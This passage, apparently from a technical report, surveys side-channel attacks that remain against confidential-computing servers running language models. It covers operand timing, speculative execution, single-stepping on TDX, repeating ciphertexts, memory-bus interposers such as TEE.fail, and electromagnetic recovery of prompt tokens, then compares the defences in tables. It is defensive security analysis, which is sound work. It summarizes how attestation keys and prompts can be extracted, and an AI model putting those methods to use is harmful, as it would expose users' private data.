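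Hiding the same things from the host takes more computation. The host may notice when the GPU stops sending results to the CPU, so the GPU would have to generate dummy tokens until the 10 seconds are up. At 20 milliseconds each, that is 175 tokens, or 58% more decoding for this reply.

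## Side channels that remain

Even if a model server accessed the same addresses for every prompt of a given length and padded its messages and response times, it could still leak information. Its processor would take longer to compute with some numbers than others, predict which way branches will go, and draw power that varies with the data. On some machines, the host could also see when an encrypted value in memory changes.

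Obliviousness protects against attacks that infer which addresses a program accessed, because those addresses don't depend on the secrets. An oblivious program is still vulnerable to attacks that extract the contents of memory or registers, or the hardware's attestation keys.

### Instructions that take longer on some values

Constant-time programs avoid using secrets in instructions whose duration varies, such as integer division. *Obelix* (Wichelmann, Rabich et al., 2025) cites latencies on an Intel processor of 3 to 4 clock cycles for multiplication and 5 to 89 for division.

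Researchers timed single instructions inside an SGX enclave, a million times each. Division was easy to identify by its timing, but they could not tell multiplication from a register copy because entering and leaving the enclave adds noise that hides a difference of a few cycles. Where the leak matters, they suggest replacing division with other arithmetic operations.

A host can also time short stretches of a program by measuring the interval between two page faults, as in the T-Time attack on TDX. According to *T-time attack analysis*, a post on the Flashbots forum, the attack worked on several vulnerable libraries, and Intel replied that no further action was required. The researchers tested it under favourable conditions, including a slow, fixed processor clock and their own code inside the guest.

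Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, and some processors take much longer over subnormal numbers, which are extremely close to zero. Programs can usually set the processor to treat these as zero, which changes the results very slightly.

Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a matrix-multiplication unit in its recent Xeon server processors, does not have the floating-point leak that earlier researchers used against neural networks. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this but found a different leak, in which AMX runs faster when more operands are zero. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took an average of 54,005 cycles when no operands were zero, 45,953 when half were and 38,747 when all were. The unit apparently skips some of the work for zeros.

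Dizani and colleagues worked out which of 64 hidden weights in a single-layer network were zero by sending it chosen inputs and timing the replies. This took 50 minutes, or about 77 bits an hour, which is tiny compared with a tokenizer's leak. If the prompt were private instead of the weights, the same effect might reveal roughly how many of a layer's inputs are zero, but they did not test this.

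The difference was significant only when the matrix unit had been idle. Keeping it active removes the leak but raises power consumption by 2.59% to 12.33%. A busy server would probably keep the unit active anyway, although a malicious host could pause the server until the unit went idle.

Intel's Data Operand Independent Timing (DOIT) is meant to make the time an instruction takes independent of the values it operates on. A developer who relies on it has to check that it covers every instruction the program uses on secrets, and that the host can't turn it off.

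Future processors could add new leaks of this kind. Flanders, Sharma and colleagues (2024) studied optimizations that chipmakers have not yet deployed, including silent stores, where the processor skips a write that would leave memory unchanged. Oblivious programs often write back an old value to hide that nothing changed, so silent stores could reveal which writes changed memory. Flanders and colleagues argue that the problem has no general fix in source code, and they built tools that rewrite programs automatically.

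Another approach is to build support for data-oblivious programs into the processor. *Blackout* (ElAtali, Gülmez and colleagues, 2025) did this with a research processor and measured an average slowdown of 1.5%.

### Branch prediction and speculative execution

When a processor reaches a branch, it predicts the outcome from a record of earlier branches. An observer who can probe this record may learn which way a program branched. Rane, Lin and Tiwari's *Raccoon* lists the branch predictor, caches and the memory address bus among the channels that attackers have exploited. Constant-time code has no secret-dependent branches, so it puts nothing secret in the record, provided the compiler does not add such branches.

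Speculative execution is harder to deal with. The processor starts executing the predicted path before it has checked the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but data it fetched can stay in the cache.

Suppose an oblivious program holds a private token number in a register while it scans a table. The program only compares this number with others and never uses it as an address. After a wrong prediction, however, the processor might briefly run other code that does use that register as an address. That read would leave a trace in the cache that depends on the token, even though the program as written never makes it.

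This undermines an assumption behind the ORAM designs described earlier, which treat registers as private. OTRO computes its hash and its secret order in registers, and Circuit ORAM uses them to hold the block it is moving. Wichelmann and colleagues also assume that registers are safe, and they exclude speculative attacks from their threat model.

Some processor flaws have exposed register contents more directly. Downfall, which the blog Unmitigated Risk lists among the attacks on SGX in 2023, leaked data from vector registers. Fast oblivious programs use these registers for their masks and selections.

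The remedies are to install processor updates, add instructions that stop speculation at dangerous points, and prevent the host from sharing a processor core with the guest. Attestation can help because it reports the firmware's security version, so a user's device can reject a machine that lacks the latest updates.

Researchers have demonstrated speculative attacks on many processors, but Hornetz and colleagues recovered prompts from TDX without using one. If oblivious tokenizers block that easier method, attackers will have more reason to try speculative attacks.

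Ordinary flaws in the enclave's trusted software can be even worse, because they can let the host read the guest's memory directly, without having to infer anything from the addresses the guest accesses. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) found one flaw that let the host fully compromise a guest and four that leaked the TDX Module's confidential memory. Intel has fixed all five, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers.

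### Single-stepping and instruction counting

Single-stepping makes other side channels more precise. A host that interrupts the guest after every instruction can check the cache at each step, time each instruction, or count instructions.

Counting instructions can expose differences too small for a cache attack to detect. Suppose the clinic's program runs five instructions for yes and six for no, and all of them fit in one cache line. The host sees the same line in both cases, but it can learn the answer from the instruction count.

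The TDX Module defends against this. When an interrupt stops the guest, the module checks how far the guest has moved through its code and how much time has passed. If both are suspiciously small, the module lets the guest run a random number of further instructions, up to 32, before returning control to the host.

*TDXdown* (Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, 2024) describes two attacks that defeat the defence against single-stepping. The first distorts the module's measurement of time so that single-stepping looks like normal execution. The second, StumbleStepping, works because the module runs the extra instructions one at a time, which leaves cache traces that the host can count. The paper uses StumbleStepping to recover a signing key from the wolfSSL library.

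*TDXDown* (2024) reports that Intel said it had fixed the timing weakness in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module, and rated its severity at 2.5 out of 10. Intel considered instruction counting outside the scope of the module's defence and said the maintainers of the attacked libraries needed to fix flaws in them.

*TDXploit* reports defeating the repair and single-stepping on the updated module with an accuracy above 99.99%, higher than without any defence. The researchers used their own guest to recover the internal state of the defence and then predict its behaviour. Swidowski and colleagues call such measures defence in depth, meaning extra protection rather than a guarantee.

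Stepping is slow, at 3.7 milliseconds per instruction, so a million instructions would take about an hour. A host would have to let the guest run normally until it reached the targeted code, perhaps using page faults to locate it, and step only there. Stepping through a few instructions can be enough. TDXploit, for example, combined stepping with a cache attack to recover the secret used to generate one-time login codes from a single run.

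Constant-time code protects well against counting because it runs the same instructions for every secret. Code that is oblivious only down to cache lines may not protect against it, as the clinic example shows. Stepping also lets the host time each instruction separately, which makes it easier to detect operands that affect an instruction's duration. According to Wichelmann and colleagues, nobody had proposed a hardware defence against stepping for AMD's SEV, so correct software matters even more there.

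Attackers have broken constant-time code by observing ciphertexts, so Wilke and colleagues' claim that such code defeats all known side-channel attacks is too strong.

### Ciphertexts that repeat

Memory encryption in current confidential virtual machines is deterministic. On SEV-SNP, for example, the ciphertext of each 16-byte block depends only on the key, the physical address and the value, so writing the same value to the same address again produces the same ciphertext. Wichelmann and colleagues explain that giving every write a different ciphertext requires storing extra data, which is practical for a small enclave but not for many gigabytes of memory.

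Suppose the clinic's program stores the answer *b* for each patient in turn at the same address. A host that can read the encrypted memory sees one ciphertext for yes and another for no. It can't decrypt either, but it can tell which patients have the same answer, and if it knows one patient's answer, it can work out the rest.

Oblivious programs are especially exposed because they often rewrite the same addresses. *Zebrafix* (2025) gives the example of a constant-time swap, which writes both values back whether or not it exchanges them. If the values differ, the ciphertexts change only when the swap happens.

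This would break the bitonic sort described earlier. In its first step, the list 7, 2, 9, 4 changes only at positions 1 and 2, while 1, 3, 5, 8 changes only at positions 3 and 4, even though the program accesses the same addresses in both cases. If each item had its own encrypted block, a host that saw the ciphertexts after every step could reconstruct the original order. An ORAM that reshuffles its table this way would also reveal its secret order. The usual security proofs avoid the problem by assuming that the program encrypts each block afresh, but the memory hardware does not.

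Chipmakers now mostly prevent software from reading the ciphertexts:

| Platform | Does the same value at the same address give the same ciphertext? | Can the host's software read it? |
|---|---|---|
| First version of SGX | No | No |
| Newer SGX | Yes | No |
| TDX | Yes | No, it receives a fixed pattern instead |
| SEV-SNP without ciphertext hiding | Yes | Yes |
| SEV-SNP with ciphertext hiding | Yes | No |

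AMD offers ciphertext hiding on its current processors, but the operator has to enable it. Asad and colleagues explain that a guest can require the feature as a condition of launching, and that the attestation report shows whether it is active. A user's device can therefore refuse to send a prompt to a machine without it.

On older machines, the program has to make the ciphertexts fresh itself. Wichelmann and colleagues describe three ways:

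- It can combine each value with a new random mask before writing it.
- It can store a counter beside the value and increase the counter at every write.
- It can write the value to a different address each time.

The Obelix system uses counters for its main data store. Each 16-byte block holds 8 bytes of data and an 8-byte counter, so the data takes up twice the memory, but no ciphertext repeats for at least 2^64 writes. For its working areas, Obelix uses new addresses instead of counters.

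Obelix also hides which code is running. It cuts the program into blocks that all have the same sequence of instruction types and memory accesses, and fetches each block through an oblivious store. It uses linear scans for both code and data. The paper estimates that Path ORAM would become faster than a scan only at about 1,900 blocks, because an oblivious client has to do so much work on each path.

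The full system slowed test programs by factors of 171 to 88,852. In the worst case, a cryptographic key exchange took nearly 80 seconds instead of 0.9 milliseconds. Making the ciphertexts fresh accounted for little of this, adding less than 15% to the running time of six of the seven programs and about 75% to the other. The share could be larger in a program that was not already so slow. A server with a public tokenizer doesn't need to hide its code, so it could use fresh ciphertexts with ordinary constant-time code and avoid most of the overhead.

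*Zebrafix* also relies on counters, and *CipherGuard* (2025) uses a compiler to protect cryptographic programs. Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted machine-learning model weights through ciphertexts.

### Devices on the memory bus

Even if the processor's access rules block reads by software, someone with physical access to the machine can install an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and records the traffic between them. This traffic includes addresses and ciphertexts.

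Two attacks of this kind in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on SGX machines with DDR4 memory. In October that year, TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, which newer servers use. It extracted keys from TDX and from SEV-SNP with ciphertext hiding turned on (The Hacker News, 2025). The device costs about $1,000, according to Unmitigated Risk.

*TEE.fail* (2025) exploits repeating ciphertexts by building a dictionary that matches them to values, which is feasible for data that takes only a few likely values. The attack recovered secrets including attestation keys, which sign the reports that users check to confirm an enclave is genuine.

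An attacker with such a key could run a service on an unprotected machine and sign a false report that it was in an enclave. Users' devices would accept the report and send the users' prompts, which the attacker could read directly. SecurityWeek notes that the stolen keys also undermine NVIDIA's GPU enclaves, because an attacker can use them to run AI workloads without protection. If a device accepts reports from any genuine processor, the key may not have to come from the operator's own machines.

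ORAM only partly protects against an interposer. It hides the meaning of the addresses, and fresh ciphertexts hide whether a value has changed. Neither protects the platform's attestation key, because the developer of a tokenizer does not control the code that uses that key.

In OTRO's threat model, Lee and colleagues give the adversary physical access to the server but assume that the enclaves still work. OTRO would hide token lookups on the memory bus from this adversary, but the assumption leaves a gap because an adversary able to carry out TEE.fail could bypass OTRO altogether.

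Intel says physical attacks of this kind remain outside its threat model, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations. The operator would have to restrict access to its machines, and users' devices would have to check that an attested processor belongs to a known, guarded data centre. These measures would protect users better against a dishonest technician than against the operator itself.

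### Power and electromagnetic emissions

A processor's power consumption depends partly on the values it handles. Power consumption can affect clock speed, so these values can change how long a computation takes, which the Hertzbleed attack exploits. Dizani and colleagues report that Hertzbleed leaks 10.5 bits an hour, even slower than their own attack. They note that another attack, Platypus, leaks faster by reading the processor's built-in power meter, which is now restricted to privileged software. That restriction alone does not protect an enclave, because its host is privileged.

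Someone close to the chip can learn far more from its electromagnetic emissions. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recorded these emissions from a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, running the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They held a probe under the circuit board, directly below the processor, and measured emissions during the last matrix multiplication, which computes a score for every possible next token.

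That multiplication uses the same addresses for every text, so obliviousness cannot prevent the leak found in the experiment. Alhalawani and colleagues collected 120,750 recordings covering 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "HIV". A classifier identified the word in new recordings with 97.2% accuracy.

They also estimated the model's hidden state, the vector it multiplies by the last matrix, and used this to rank all 128,256 tokens. For words in the training recordings, the top-ranked token was correct 94.3% of the time. For new words, the correct token was among the first 100 in 67% of cases, with a median rank of 54. They could recover a prompt's general meaning from the same hidden state, but not its exact wording.

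Measurement was much easier than it would be in a data centre. The board ran one model at a fixed clock speed, the replies had a set form, and an electrical signal marked the start of each measurement (the researchers do not assume a real attacker would have this signal). A server with dozens of cores working on many prompts would produce a noisier signal. The results are therefore strong evidence of a risk for small devices in accessible places, but only weak evidence about servers.

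Shielding and physical guards are the main remedies. Programmers can also use masking, which splits a value into random parts so that no single operation handles the value itself. Cryptographic programs often use masking, but it would add a great deal of arithmetic to a large model.

### Can anyone observe GPU memory?

Much of the case for protecting only the tokenizer and detokenizer depends on the assumption that a host cannot observe accesses to memory inside the GPU's package. A TEE.fail-style interposer needs an exposed connection between a processor and a memory module, which these GPUs lack.

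Packaging does not stop software attacks, but the GPU's driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine, so the host does not manage the GPU's memory as it does the CPU's and cannot use the simple page-fault attack that works on TDX. Giving each customer a whole GPU also keeps other customers' programs out of its cache.

The evidence against the assumption is indirect. The attack on Apple's M1 relied on a cache shared by the CPU and GPU, which NVIDIA's server GPUs do not have. Alhalawani and colleagues cite two earlier studies that used electromagnetic measurements to recover neural-network weights from GPUs. One used a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer, and the other targeted Tensor Cores, the matrix units that NVIDIA also builds into its server chips. Both attacks recover values instead of addresses and require a probe near the chip.

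TEE.fail does not attack the GPU's memory, but an attacker can use it to trick a user into sending data to a GPU with protection turned off. Even with protection on, the host can see when encrypted data moves between the CPU and GPU, and how much.

None of these studies shows a host observing which embedding row an H100 reads. This supports relying on the assumption for now, but researchers have studied GPUs for far less time than CPUs. If the assumption failed, embedding lookups and the choice of experts could reveal the text. Scanning the embedding table on the GPU would protect the lookups with little computation, but protecting the choice of experts would take much more.

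### The remaining channels compared

| Channel | What it can expose | Does obliviousness help? | What else helps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operand-dependent durations | Properties of the values, such as how many are zero | No | Avoiding variable instructions; DOIT; keeping the matrix unit active | Strong for division; one study of AMX, on a tiny network |
| Branch prediction | Which way secret branches went | Yes, if the code has no secret branches | Checking the compiled program | Strong |
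| Speculative execution | Contents of registers and memory | No | Processor updates; speculation barriers; separate cores | Strong on older processors; untested on oblivious tokenizers |
| Single-stepping and instruction counting | Small differences in the instructions run | Yes, if the code is constant-time | A better defence in the TDX Module | Strong, on real TDX machines |
| Ciphertexts read by software | Whether a value changed or repeated | No, and frequent rewriting adds to the leak | Ciphertext hiding; counters, masks or new addresses | Strong on older SEV-SNP machines; blocked on TDX |
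| Addresses seen on the memory bus | Which items the program used | Yes | Physical guards | Strong |
| Keys extracted through the memory bus | Everything sent to a falsely attested machine | No | Physical guards; accepting only known machines | Strong, including on DDR5 servers |
| Power and electromagnetic emissions | Tokens, hidden states and weights | No | Shielding; physical guards; masking | Strong for small devices; weak for servers |
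| Accesses to GPU memory | Embedding lookups and expert choices | Yes | A whole GPU for each customer | Shown on Apple's M1, not on server GPUs |
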